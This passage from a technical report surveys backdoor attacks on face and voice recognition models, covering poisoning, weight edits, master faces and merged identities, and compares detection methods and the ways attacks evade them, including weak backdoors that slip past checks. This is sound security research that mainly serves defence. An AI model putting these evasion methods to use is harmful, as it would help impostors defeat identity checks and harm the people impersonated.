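| Ben | 0.00 | 1.00 |
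| Ben with the trigger | 0.95 | 0.32 |

At FaceNet's example threshold of 0.45, Ben passes as Anna when he wears the trigger, but Anna never passes as Ben. Wearing the trigger would not help her, because it moves faces toward her own embedding. The attack works in only one direction even though the score is symmetric, meaning that swapping the photos in any comparison would give the same score.

The direction disappears if Ben enrols with the trigger on. His template is then (0.95, 0.32), and Anna's bare face scores 0.95 against it.

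### Random changes to a network's weights

The attack of Dumford and Scheirer, which they posted in 2018 and published at a conference in 2020, begins with a break-in. The attacker has gained control of a computer that runs a face recognition system, and wants the system to accept their bare face as that of an enrolled user. They search for suitable weights by trial and error:

1. They choose an impostor, an enrolled target and one layer of the network.
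2. They pick a small random share of the layer's weights and add random amounts to them.
3. They test the altered network on photos of the impostor, the enrolled users and other strangers.
4. After many attempts with the same weights, they keep the version that most often accepts the impostor as the target, as long as accuracy on everyone else has fallen by no more than 1.5 percentage points. They then continue from that version with a different set of weights.

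For faces, the score that guides the search is the number of wrong decisions plus the number of rejected impostor photos, divided by the total number of photos. A rejected impostor photo therefore counts twice. Lower scores are better.

In a first experiment on handwritten digits, the network accepted 0 to 4 as valid users and rejected 5 to 9 as "other". For almost every combination of layer and rejected digit, the search found a version of the network that reliably mistook that digit for a valid one, while accuracy on other inputs stayed within 0.5 points of the original. This attack works in only one direction because the network has no output specific to the rejected digit.

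The face system used a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on VGGFace2. Dumford and Scheirer removed its classification layers so that it produced an embedding of 2,048 numbers. They enrolled 500 people by averaging the embeddings of 100 photos of each, then compared the embeddings of new photos with these averages by cosine similarity. The unaltered system was 88.7% accurate.

The search covered 150 impostor–target pairs, with 300 to 400 altered networks for each, and changed 1% of the first layer's weights at a time. A couple of hundred attempts took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors. For 38% of the pairs, the search found a network that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time, a low threshold given that the system gets 11.3% of ordinary decisions wrong. For 15% of the pairs, the acceptance rate was at least 40%, and a few networks reached 75%.

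Zehavi and colleagues put the attack's average success rate at about 37%. Dumford and Scheirer's published averages cover only the networks that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time. If the 37% comes from those averages, the average over all 150 pairs can be at most about 23% (0.38 × 37% + 0.62 × 15%). Even that may be too high, because Dumford and Scheirer describe no final test on photos outside the set that guided the search. Some of the chosen networks may have done well on the search photos by chance.

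### Do class averages explain the direction?

Dumford and Scheirer don't report testing whether the target could pass as the impostor, so their results don't show that the backdoor was one-directional. Zehavi and colleagues call the system a prototypical network, which compares inputs with class averages, and attribute the asymmetry to that design.

An original calculation suggests that averaging has only a small effect. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and let $a$ be the average of the impostor's embeddings and $b$ the average of the victim's. The mean scores in the two directions are

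$$\text{impostor as victim: }\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert}\qquad\text{victim as impostor: }\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

The mean scores in the two directions differ only if the two people's average embeddings, $a$ for the impostor and $b$ for the victim, have different lengths. The more alike a person's photos are, the longer the average. If two photos of the impostor typically have a cosine of 0.7 and two of the victim 0.5, the lengths are about 0.84 and 0.71. With $a\cdot b=0.35$, the impostor scores 0.49 on average against the victim's template, and the victim scores 0.42 against the impostor's. At a threshold of 0.45, a person with very consistent photos could therefore pass as someone with varied photos more often than the reverse.

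A merge also works in both directions when each person's template is averaged from many photos. A last-layer merge gives two people the same mean direction, so their averaged templates would be nearly identical, and any probe would score about the same against both.

The timing of the attack can matter much more. In Dumford and Scheirer's scenario, the attacker alters a system that is already running, so the stored templates come from the clean network while new probes go through the altered one. Suppose the clean network places Anna at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1), and the alteration moves Ben's photos to (0.8, 0.6) without affecting Anna's. Ben now scores 0.8 against Anna's template. If he enrolled before the alteration, Anna scores 0 against his template, so the backdoor is one-directional even without a trigger. If he enrols afterwards, she scores 0.8 and the backdoor works in both directions.

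Dumford and Scheirer do not state whether they recomputed the averages for each altered network. This uncertainty doesn't affect a merge planted before the system goes into use, because the edited network then computes every template and probe.

### One-way mistakes in a classifier

The attacker in *Invisible Poisoning* supplies correctly labeled training photos with changes too faint to notice. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, searches for changes that are hard to see but effective. The trained network handles ordinary photos correctly but misidentifies the photos the attacker has chosen. These photos need no alteration, so the impostor needs no accessory.

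*DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with the same lead author, describes a similar attack that uses a generator network. The generator adds faint features of the impostor to photos of the victim, which are still labeled with the victim's name. One part of its training loss limits the visible change, and another moves the photo's features toward the impostor's. In the test on LFW, the generator added features of Ted Williams to photos of Abdulaziz Kamilov. A classifier trained on these photos learns to associate these features with Kamilov, so it identifies an unaltered photo of Williams as Kamilov.

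The attack succeeded up to 91.74% of the time on face data with 7% of the training examples poisoned. The researchers also ran the *Invisible Poisoning* attack on the same classifiers, and it was less effective on all four datasets. They claim theirs is the first poisoning attack with completely unaltered triggers, although in their comparison they also describe the triggers in *Invisible Poisoning* as unaltered.

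Here the backdoor's direction does follow from the type of model. A classifier compares a photo with a list of names, so there are no two photos to swap. It can label Williams as Kamilov without labeling Kamilov as Williams. The poisoned photos mainly make the first error more likely, because all of Kamilov's photos, altered or not, still carry his own name. If the impostor's name isn't on the list, as with a stranger, the classifier can't mistake the victim for the impostor.

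The glasses attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) is one-directional for the same reason. It would also be one-directional in a similarity model, as long as the impostor enrolled without the glasses.

A backdoor in a classifier could become symmetric if a developer discarded the model's list of names and compared its embeddings instead. If the poisoning has moved Williams's embeddings close to Kamilov's, each man would pass as the other. No one appears to have published a test of this.

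### Side effects of a two-way backdoor

A merge that works both ways helps two accomplices who want to swap passports, but it is less convenient for someone who merges himself with a stranger. If Ben merges himself with Anna, she could unlock his phone, though she has no reason to try. If the police put her on a watch list, the cameras will also flag Ben. An authority that compares new applicants with its existing gallery might notice that the two appear to be one person. If the backdoor required a trigger, Ben's ordinary photos would never match Anna's, and he would avoid these problems.

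A master face has a more dramatic side effect, because almost anyone can get into the attacker's account if the attacker enrols. The comparison head used by Guo and colleagues takes absolute differences, so it gives two photos the same score in either order. The poisoned training pairs always had the attacker's photo first, but the head can't learn that order from the differences.

In published tests with a poisoning rate of 2%, single photos of the attackers matched 82% to 97% of the photos in LFW. If one of those photos were the enrolled template, the same share of LFW photos would pass as the attacker, so a group of people could travel on one passport. But if the police put the attacker's photo on a watch list, it would match almost every traveller, and the operator would soon notice.

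A supplier could avoid this with a head that uses signed differences, probe minus template. In the earlier toy verifier, the master face passes because the last term of the formula adds a large bonus when the second feature differs by more than 1. If that term uses the signed difference instead, presenting the attacker's face against Ben's template gives a difference of +2.4, and the score is still 17.4, a match. When Ben presents his face against the attacker's template, the difference is −2.4, the last term stays at zero, and the score is −10.6. The attacker can then open other people's accounts, but those people can't open the attacker's. This is a constructed example, and a real head would have to learn the distinction from suitable training pairs.

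### Why matches do not chain

If Anna matches Ben and Ben matches Carla, Anna may still not match Carla. Suppose their embeddings lie in a plane at 0°, 50° and 100°. A cosine threshold of 0.45 accepts angles up to 63°. Anna and Ben match with a cosine of 0.64, as do Ben and Carla, but Anna and Carla don't match because their cosine is −0.17. Two matches guarantee a third only if their angles add up to no more than 63°, for instance if both cosines are at least 0.86.

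A master face depends on matching not being transitive. Everyone matches the attacker, but strangers still don't match one another, so ordinary accuracy stays high. However, in a system that links street-camera sightings by chaining matches together, a single picture of the attacker could join thousands of strangers into one supposed person.

Last-layer merges do chain: if Anna is merged first with Ben and then with Carla, Ben also passes as Carla.

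### Which backdoor suits which purpose?

In the table, a "victim" is a person whom the attacker can impersonate. The trigger can be a person's own face or voice.

| Attack | Trigger | Number of victims | Can a victim pass as the attacker? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-framed glasses (2017), Chen and colleagues | Glasses | One | No, in a classifier | Impersonation |
| Random weight changes, Dumford and Scheirer | Impostor's face | One | Not tested | Impersonation |
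| Correctly labelled poison, *Invisible Poisoning* and *DeepPoison* | Impostor's face | One | No, in a classifier | Impersonation |
| One-to-one trigger, Unnervik | Pattern on the impostor's face | One | Only if the impostor enrols with the trigger | Impersonation |
| All-to-one trigger, Le Roux and colleagues | Pattern on both faces | One insider | Yes, if both enrol and log in with the trigger | Shared access to an account |
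| Tones for groups of speakers, Zhai and colleagues | One of 20 tones | 45–64% of accounts | No, customers' speech contains no tone | Impersonation |
| Master face, Guo and colleagues | Attacker's face | Almost everyone | Yes, if the attacker enrols | Impersonation |
| Universal identity, Zhao and colleagues | Attacker's voice | Most speakers | Probably, if the attacker enrols | Impersonation |
| Merged-class backdoor, Zehavi and colleagues | Either person's face | One per merge | Yes | Impersonation, false linkage |
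| Shattered-class backdoor, Zehavi and colleagues | Hidden person's face | None | Does not apply | Anonymity |

A one-directional trigger is the most discreet way to impersonate an unwilling victim, because the impostor's own account stays safe and their ordinary photos raise no suspicion. However, it only works where the impostor can wear the accessory. A merge is more practical at a passport gate, where officers may ask travellers to remove accessories. A master face suits an attacker who doesn't yet know whose passport they will use.

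False linkage means making the system treat pictures of two people as sightings of one person, for example to create an alibi. A merge does this without any preparation by the two people, but it links them all the time. The system might repeatedly report the same person at opposite ends of a city, which would look suspicious. An accomplice could wear a one-directional trigger only when the alibi is needed, if the cameras can see it clearly.

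Impersonation backdoors are a poor substitute for shattering when the goal is anonymity. After a merge, Ben still matches his own photo on a watch list. In the toy example, the trigger hides him from that list because he scores only 0.32 against his own template. But pictures of him with the trigger still match one another, so cameras could follow him from street to street under Anna's name.

Hiding can also depend on which side of the comparison a photo is on. Zehavi and colleagues cite Fawkes, a 2020 privacy tool that keeps a person's natural photos from matching altered photos of them. It works only if the gallery contains the altered photos, and two natural photos from street cameras still match each other. A person on a watch list cannot choose which photos the police use, so they would need a shattered-class backdoor, which keeps two natural photos of the same person from matching.

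## Can a backdoored model be found before it is used?

A standard accuracy test such as LFW would not reveal a Weight Surgery backdoor. To find a backdoor before the model is used, the buyer has to examine the training data, the network's response to altered pictures, or the weights. Most standard checks are designed for classifiers and rely on class labels or a trigger pattern, but a face extractor may have no classes, and a backdoor triggered by a person's own face has no added pattern to find.

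### Searching for a trigger class by class

The best-known search for triggers comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, which appeared in 2019. In a backdoored classifier, a small pattern is enough to move any image into the attacker's target class, whereas moving images into another class takes a much larger change. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, describe the search in three steps:

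1. The defender picks a class and computes the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images from all other classes to it.
2. They repeat this for every class.
3. They check whether one of the patterns is much smaller than the rest.

With $s_k$ for the size of the pattern found for class $k$ and $\tilde s$ for the median size, the anomaly index is

$$AI=\frac{|\min_k s_k-\tilde s|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_k|s_k-\tilde s|}$$

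An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor. If five classes have patterns of size 10, 50, 52, 55 and 60, the median is 52 and the median absolute deviation is 3. The first class is 42 below the median, so its index is 42/(1.4826 × 3), or about 9.4, and it looks like an attacker's target.

A learned comparison head has only two outputs, match and no match, and Qiu and colleagues proved that Neural Cleanse's index is always 0.67 for a model with two classes. If the two patterns have sizes 10 and 90, each differs from the median of 50 by 40. The index divides this deviation by 1.4826 times the median deviation, which is also 40, so the result is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same result. Neural Cleanse would therefore pass every verifier of this kind, including one with a master face.

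Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by going through a model's output classes, and a system that compares embeddings with a fixed distance measure has none. *BadEncoder* (2021), which describes an attack on general-purpose image networks, notes that Neural Cleanse cannot be applied directly to a network that only produces embeddings. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) covers both recognition and verification but tests Neural Cleanse only on recognition, because the method needs target labels.

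A company could get round this by training a temporary classifier on top of the extractor, with one class for each employee, and scanning that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on ordinary images in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. The attacker's target was a photo of the digit one from a collection of house numbers. A classifier for house numbers had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the detection threshold of 2. Classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, built on the same backdoored network, had indices of 1.23 and 1.49. The company would therefore probably miss a trigger whose target is not an employee. It might also miss one whose target is an employee, because in the *BadEncoder* tests the index stayed below 2 even when the classifier included the target class.

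Neural Cleanse also has trouble with deep classifiers. Qiu and colleagues tested it on four networks with 19 to 152 layers and two datasets, using a small patch of the kind it should find easily. It distinguished the clean network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations, which involved the shallowest network. It flagged both networks in two combinations and neither in the other five.

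### Grouping the training photos

Someone who trains a network on collected photos can check the photos for poison. The method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) relies on the network labelling poisoned and genuine examples for different reasons. The network recognises Carla by her features, but it labels a stranger with a sticker as Carla because of the sticker. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the outputs of its last hidden layer for all photos labelled "Carla", and uses k-means to split them into two groups. If some of the photos are poisoned, one group should hold the genuine pictures and the other the strangers.

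The method always produces two groups, even from clean data, as Guo and colleagues point out in their overview, so the defender also has to judge whether the split indicates a backdoor. Defenders commonly measure how well the groups are separated, but the overview reports that separation is poor when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that arise without an attacker, and there the measure did not distinguish sets with triggered images from clean ones.

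Metric learning often uses identity labels, so a company that trains its own extractor could run this check on each person. It seems best suited to the all-to-one attack with false labels. But Unnervik and Marcel (2022) note in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* that such methods rely on assumptions like a maximum poisoning rate. Even at the 0.05% poisoning rate that Le Roux and colleagues tested, false photos would make up about 98% of the photos under an average person's label. A defender who assumed the smaller group was poisoned would then delete the genuine photos.

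Someone who buys a finished model has no training photos to group. With Weight Surgery, even the original developer would find nothing by grouping them, because the attack doesn't change the training data.

### A search without classes

Feng and colleagues replaced the question "which class does a small pattern lead to?" with one that needs no classes: can a small pattern give all images nearly the same embedding? They call their method DECREE. It stamps a pattern $t$ on each image $x_p$ through a mask $m$, whose values run from 0 for an untouched pixel to 1 for a replaced one:

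$$x'_p=(1-m)\,x_p+m\,t$$

With $f$ for the network and $N$ for the number of images in a batch, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

If the mask's size comes to less than a tenth of the largest possible input, DECREE reports a backdoor.

In one comparison, the embeddings of 1,024 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 on a clean network, and adding the attacker's trigger raised it only to 0.29. On a backdoored network, the trigger raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99. Feng and colleagues tested the detector DECREE on 444 networks, 333 of them backdoored. It classified 97.7% to 99.1% correctly, depending on which dataset the attacker's target came from, and took 15 to 20 seconds per network. It also worked with images from outside the network's training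 data.

One attack designed to avoid detection keeps triggered images from becoming too similar to one another. In a test, the backdoored network passed DECREE's check, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which would still be high enough for most intruders. DECREE can also miss triggers that cover the whole image and attacks that are weak to begin with.

None of these networks verified faces. DECREE should suit the all-to-one attack, in which any two people with the sticker match, but its settings would need changing. At a threshold of 0.30, two wearers match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while DECREE searches for a patch that raises it to 0.99. A clean face network also gives similar embeddings to any two pictures with the same face pasted into them, so a large enough patch in the middle of the picture will always satisfy the search. A defender would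 have to measure how large a patch clean face networks need and look for a network that needs a much smaller one.

No search of this kind can find a merged-class or shattered-class backdoor, because Anna's ordinary photos activate it. Zehavi and colleagues argue that this makes defenses unlikely to work if they reconstruct a trigger, remove it from inputs or filter out inputs that contain it. The buyer could instead test the network on photos of real people. Photos of 10,000 people would give them nearly 50 million pairs to check, but they would discover a merge only if both targets were among those 10,000 people.

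### Comparing files

A simple way to check a downloaded model is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from the contents of a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. If the developer publishes the hash of the original model, a border agency can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. The hashes would differ if someone had edited the copy's last layer.

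Comparing the model file's hash with the original's works only if the agency expects an exact copy. If a supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the model for passport photos, the hash will differ, and it won't show whether the supplier also added a backdoor. An attacker can exploit this by presenting a Weight Surgery edit as fine-tuning, as Zehavi and colleagues propose. A matching hash doesn't help either if the original developer planted the backdoor.

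The agency can narrow the problem by hashing each layer separately. If the supplier claims to have changed only the last layer, the hashes of all the others should match the original. The safest course is for the agency to download the original model, check its hash and fine-tune it in-house, although it would still have to trust the original developer.

### A missing dimension

Zehavi and colleagues describe a test for a last layer that doesn't match any published file. The test is to check for a direction in which the weight matrix can't produce any output. Their edit creates such a direction by projection, and the noise of ordinary training makes one very unlikely in a clean matrix.

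Suppose the last layer turns three numbers into an embedding of two, and Anna's mean direction is (0.6, 0.8). The clean matrix $W$ and the edited matrix $PW$ are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&-2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad PW=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&1.6&-0.8\\-0.6&-1.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of the edited matrix is exactly −0.75 times the first, so all its outputs lie on a single line, even though no individual entry looks odd.

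Nobody would spot this by eye in a matrix with hundreds of rows, so the defender computes the singular values. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and a zero means one output direction is missing. The clean matrix has singular values of 3.87 and 2.24, and the edited one has 2.45 and 0. In FaceNet's last layer, one projection would reduce one of the 512 singular values to zero, or to a tiny number after rounding. Zehavi and colleagues found that the edit hardly affects the distribution of the others.

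The test needs only the weights, not photos, training data or a clean copy of the model. A further calculation, new to this report, can also give a clue to the hidden person's identity. In the example, the missing direction is (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6 times the first row plus 0.8 times the second is zero everywhere. This is Anna's mean direction in the clean network. An investigator with a clean copy of the model could compare this direction with the embeddings of suspects, and Anna's should be much closer to it than anyone else's. After a merge, the missing direction would be the difference between the two people's mean directions.

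A zero singular value isn't proof of an attack, since a developer might have compressed the layer to save computing power. The test also can't rule out backdoors planted by training, which don't need to remove a dimension. Zehavi and colleagues also report a variant of their attack that leaves no zero singular value and so passes the test.

### Comparing a network with clean ones

Unnervik and Marcel look for backdoors planted by training, and their method makes no assumption about the trigger. They suppose that networks trained on the same clean data end up with similar weights, and that poisoned data would leave a network's weights somewhere unusual. The method works as follows:

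1. The defender trains several networks of the same design on data known to be clean, with a different random order each time.
2. They take the last layer from each. In FaceNet it is a table of 512 × 1,792 weights, which they treat as 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers, and they compress each vector to 76 numbers.
3. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors. This is a statistical model that describes the data as a collection of overlapping clouds and gives the probability density at any point.
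4. They score the suspect network by how probable its own vectors are under the model. A score below a threshold counts as a sign of a backdoor.

With $x_j$ for the compressed vectors of the suspect network, and $\omega_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ for the weight, centre and shape of cloud $i$, the score on a logarithmic scale is

$$\sum_j\log\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathcal N(x_j;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

The defender needs the clean training data but no poisoned examples and no backdoored networks.

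Unnervik and Marcel fine-tuned 30 clean and 22 backdoored versions of FaceNet on CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,414 photos of 10,575 people. Each backdoor let one impostor with a digital trigger pass as one victim. They used 18 of the clean networks to fit the model and tested it on the other 12 and all 22 backdoored ones. Every backdoored network scored as less probable than every clean one, which gives an AUC of 1.0. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.)

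The test included only 12 clean networks, so this result is less conclusive than it seems. A detector that wrongly flags 22% of clean networks would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 12. Unnervik and Marcel also did not fix a threshold in advance, so the AUC shows only that some threshold perfectly separated the clean networks from the backdoored ones in this test.

The clean networks may be similar largely because they all started from the same pre-trained weights and only their last layers changed. The best-fitting mixture had 1,792 clouds, one for each vector, which suggests that each vector ended up in nearly the same place every time. A clean network fine-tuned on different photos might look as unusual as a backdoored one. Unnervik and Marcel suggest testing other datasets.

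They trained the networks as classifiers with a fixed list of people, but open-set systems keep the layer they examined, so the method could be applied to a verification model. In later work on open-set models, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) compare two networks by translating embeddings between them (*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification*).

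The need for clean data also limits who can use the 2022 method. It makes more sense for a testing laboratory that checks many suppliers' versions of the same model than for a single client. A client who has given their own photos to a cloud platform for training, which Li and colleagues list as a typical attack setting, would have the data, but if they could train 18 clean networks, they could use one of those instead.

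### Trying on hats and sunglasses

A pattern reconstructed by Neural Cleanse usually looks like coloured noise, which gives a guard at a door no idea what to look for. Raj and colleagues search for real objects instead. First, they compute a raw pattern $b$ that makes the classifier $f$ assign photos $x$ to a chosen person $t$:

$$\min_b\ \mathbb E_x\big[L_{\text{CE}}(f(x+b),t)+\lambda_1\,TV(b)+\lambda_2\lVert b\rVert_1\big]$$

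The first term is small when the classifier outputs $t$. The second penalises ragged patterns, and the third penalises large ones. The researchers then take 50 accessories from the internet, including hats, masks, bow ties, sunglasses and false moustaches, and find the position and size at which each one most resembles the raw pattern. They paste each accessory onto clean photos at that position and measure its fooling rate, the share of photos that the classifier then assigns to the chosen person.

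The test of this search used 60 backdoored classifiers trained on YouTube Faces, with 1,283 people. In 50 of them the trigger was one accessory, and in the other ten the attacker had to wear two at once. The search used accessories similar to the attacker's, but different pictures. The table shows how often an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five results, and the average fooling rate of the best result. The alternative, brute force, tries every object at many positions and sizes.

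| Attack | Objects searched | Right trigger in top five | Same, brute force | Fooling rate | Same, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accessory | 50 | 74% | 56% | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| One accessory | 151 | 68% | 38% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Two accessories | 50 | 20% | 0% | 88.6% | 49.4% |

The search often finds a trigger that works even when it isn't the one the attacker chose. When the trigger was a pair of accessories, the search ranked the right pair in its top five only a fifth of the time, yet its best results fooled the classifier in 88.6% of photos. A defender who only wants to know whether the model is safe doesn't need the exact trigger.

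Raj and colleagues test whether a network has a backdoor by repeating the search for every person and flagging the network if any fooling rate exceeds a threshold. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the AUC was 0.817. At a threshold of 80%, they caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. They attribute these false alarms to accidental backdoors, which are accessories that happen to make a clean network misidentify people.

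The false alarms make a positive result hard to use. If 100 of 1,000 models on the market were backdoored, the test would flag 94 of the backdoored models and 450 clean ones, so only 17% of flagged models would have a planted backdoor. A negative result would be more useful, because only six of the 456 models that passed would be backdoored. These figures assume triggers like the ones in the experiment.

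The method needs fixed classes, because both steps target one of the classifier's outputs. For an open-set extractor, an operator could paste each accessory onto photos of different people and count how many of them then match one another. This would test for the all-to-one attack without class labels, but nobody in this literature seems to have measured how well it works. Le Roux and colleagues found that even a clean extractor often matches different people who wear the same glasses, so the operator would again need clean networks for comparison.

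### Weak backdoors and repeated attempts

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by making it less reliable. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found in tests on image classifiers that common checks, including Neural Cleanse, become much less effective when a trigger works only occasionally.

A backdoor that works only occasionally can still let an attacker through if the system doesn't limit attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, after ten attempts and about 90% after 22. A limit of three attempts lowers it to about 27%.

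At an unattended office door, an attacker can keep trying, so a backdoor with a 10% success rate may be almost as useful as one that works every time. At a passport gate, an officer would probably step in after two or three rejections. A limit on attempts protects against weak backdoors that the checks before use have missed, even if the operator doesn't know the trigger. It offers little protection against a merge that works on the first try.

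## Can a backdoored comparison be caught as it happens?

Looking for a backdoor before a model is used requires guessing what activates it, but a check during use can wait until the attacker presents the trigger. Unnervik makes this argument in his thesis, after his earlier method, which compared network weights, scaled badly. In a larger test with a different loss function, training changed an earlier layer as well as the last one. The method's AUC fell from 1.0, when only the last layer had changed, to 0.78 for the earlier layer and 0.55 to 0.57 for the last one, which is barely better than guessing.

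A check during use can't prove that a model is clean, and it has to run for as long as the model does. It also has to raise very few false alarms, because almost everyone it examines is honest.

### Two models, one photo

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, run each photo through two face networks. If the photo activates a backdoor in one of them, the two should disagree about whose face it is. Their embeddings are not directly comparable, because each network arranges faces in its own way. A linear map therefore translates the embedding $e$ from one network into the space of the other:

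$$e'=We+c$$

The score is the cosine between the translated embedding and the embedding $r$ that the other network gives the same photo:

$$s=\cos(e',r)$$

A score below a set threshold counts as a sign of a backdoor.

The operator finds the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ by showing both networks the same ordinary photos and adjusting the map until the scores are as high as possible. The photos don't need to be labelled with names, so Unnervik and colleagues could use FFHQ, a public collection of faces. About 13,000 photos were enough, and the training took seconds on one graphics card. The operator needs only the embeddings, so the method also works with a model whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

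Suppose network A places Anna at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1). Network B has the same arrangement turned by 90°, with Anna at (0, 1) and Ben at (−1, 0). The map that turns B's embeddings back is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=0$$

Ben now puts on a sticker that activates a backdoor in B, which moves his embedding close to Anna's, to (−0.32, 0.95). In A's space, this point becomes (0.95, 0.32). Network A is clean and still places Ben at (0, 1), so the score drops from 1 to 0.32.

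### How many triggers the pairs caught

The tests paired versions of FaceNet with one another and with a small ready-made network from InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project. Each backdoor let one impostor pass as one victim when a digital pattern covered part of the impostor's face. The pattern was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small white square in the middle of the face.

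The average attack success rate on FaceNet was 99% with the checkerboard but only 39% with the small square. The researchers kept the networks that scored at least 80% on ordinary accuracy, attack success, and recognizing both the victim and the impostor when the pattern was absent. That left 23 networks with the checkerboard and six with the square.

They set the check's threshold to flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of ordinary photos. The table shows the share of triggered photos the check missed at each setting.

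| Translated model | Other model | Checkerboard: 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Small square: 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 14.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 43.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 75.6% | 36.6% | 1.9% | 80.0% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 91.3% | 49.3% | 12.8% | 77.2% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
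| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

On average, the pairs missed 59% of triggered photos at the strictest setting, 22% at the middle one and 4% at the most lenient. But the most lenient setting would stop one honest traveller in 20.

It also flagged 13% to 31% of the photos with a pattern when neither model had a backdoor. The pattern may disturb the two networks differently, or the cause may be that these photos came from CASIA-WebFace, while the researchers set the threshold on FFHQ. Either way, some of the detections at the 5% setting may have little to do with the backdoor.

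### When both models have a backdoor

Unnervik argues that neither model has to be clean, as long as their backdoors differ in the impostor, the victim or the trigger. If a sticker makes Ben pass as Anna in one model and as Carla in the other, the two embeddings do not match. They also do not match if only one model reacts to the sticker, because the other still recognises Ben.

The tests partly support this. With the small square, a pair of backdoored FaceNets did about as well as a pair with one clean FaceNet. With the checkerboard, the backdoored pair missed 31.2% of triggered photos at the 1% setting, compared with 0.6% or 1.5% when one of the two was clean. Unnervik and colleagues do not explain the gap.

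A different trigger in each model may not be enough if the same person planted both. Suppose one model mistakes Ben for Anna when he wears a sticker, and the other does so when he wears red glasses. If Ben wears both, both models will place him near Anna. Using two models fails whenever a single photo can make both match it to the same victim.

To do that, the attacker has to tamper with both models, so Unnervik recommends buying them through separate supply chains. However, the most similar pairs worked best in the tests. At the 1% setting, backdoored FaceNets paired with clean ones trained on the same photos missed at most 13.2% of triggers, while those paired with InsightFace missed at least 32.4%. Similar networks probably agree more closely on ordinary photos, so a smaller disagreement stands out. But they are also more likely to share poisoned training data.

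### A backdoor that moves a face only a little

Unnervik and colleagues expect their method to work best against the most successful backdoors, because those move the impostor's embedding furthest from its usual place. An attacker could exploit this by making the backdoor no stronger than necessary.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the usual embeddings of Anna and Ben, perpendicular and of length 1, and let the trigger move Ben's embedding to $t\,a+\sqrt{1-t^2}\,b$. His cosine with Anna's template is $t$. If the other model is clean and the translation is perfect, the pair gives his photo the score

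$$s=\sqrt{1-t^2}$$

A strong backdoor with $t=0.95$ produces a score of 0.31, which is easy to spot. A weaker backdoor with $t=0.45$ produces a score of 0.89, and Ben still passes as Anna at FaceNet's example threshold. Real networks never agree perfectly, so many ordinary photos may also score 0.89 or lower.

Weight Surgery, the last-layer edit of Zehavi and colleagues, would also be hard to detect this way. If the edit removes a component of length $h$ from an embedding of length 1, the cosine between the old and new embeddings is $\sqrt{1-h^2}$, which is 0.81 after a merge and 0.55 after shattering for a person whose photos typically have a cosine of 0.7 with one another. These figures, like those for the weak trigger, were calculated for this report, and Unnervik and colleagues tested only triggers.

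A passport gate could use two models more simply, without translation. Each model compares the traveller with the passport photo, and the gate opens only if both produce a match. A clean second model would stop Ben however weak the backdoor is, because it would not match him with Anna. If each model wrongly rejects 2% of genuine travellers, the two together reject between 2% and 4%. For a watch list, the operator would have to reverse the rule and respond to a match from either model. Translation is still useful when there is only one photo, for example at enrolment.

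### Comparing two layers of one model

Khan and colleagues designed their check specifically for Weight Surgery, and it needs no second model. The edit changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers still distinguish Anna from Ben. The check measures how similar two photos are at an earlier layer and again at the last one, and flags the pair if the results contradict each other.

Their work-in-progress paper describes the following steps for FaceNet:

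1. The operator collects 64 pairs of photos of the same person and 64 pairs of different people. They run all of them through the suspect model and record the outputs of the last convolutional layer and of the last layer.
2. For each pair and each layer, they compute the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the two outputs.
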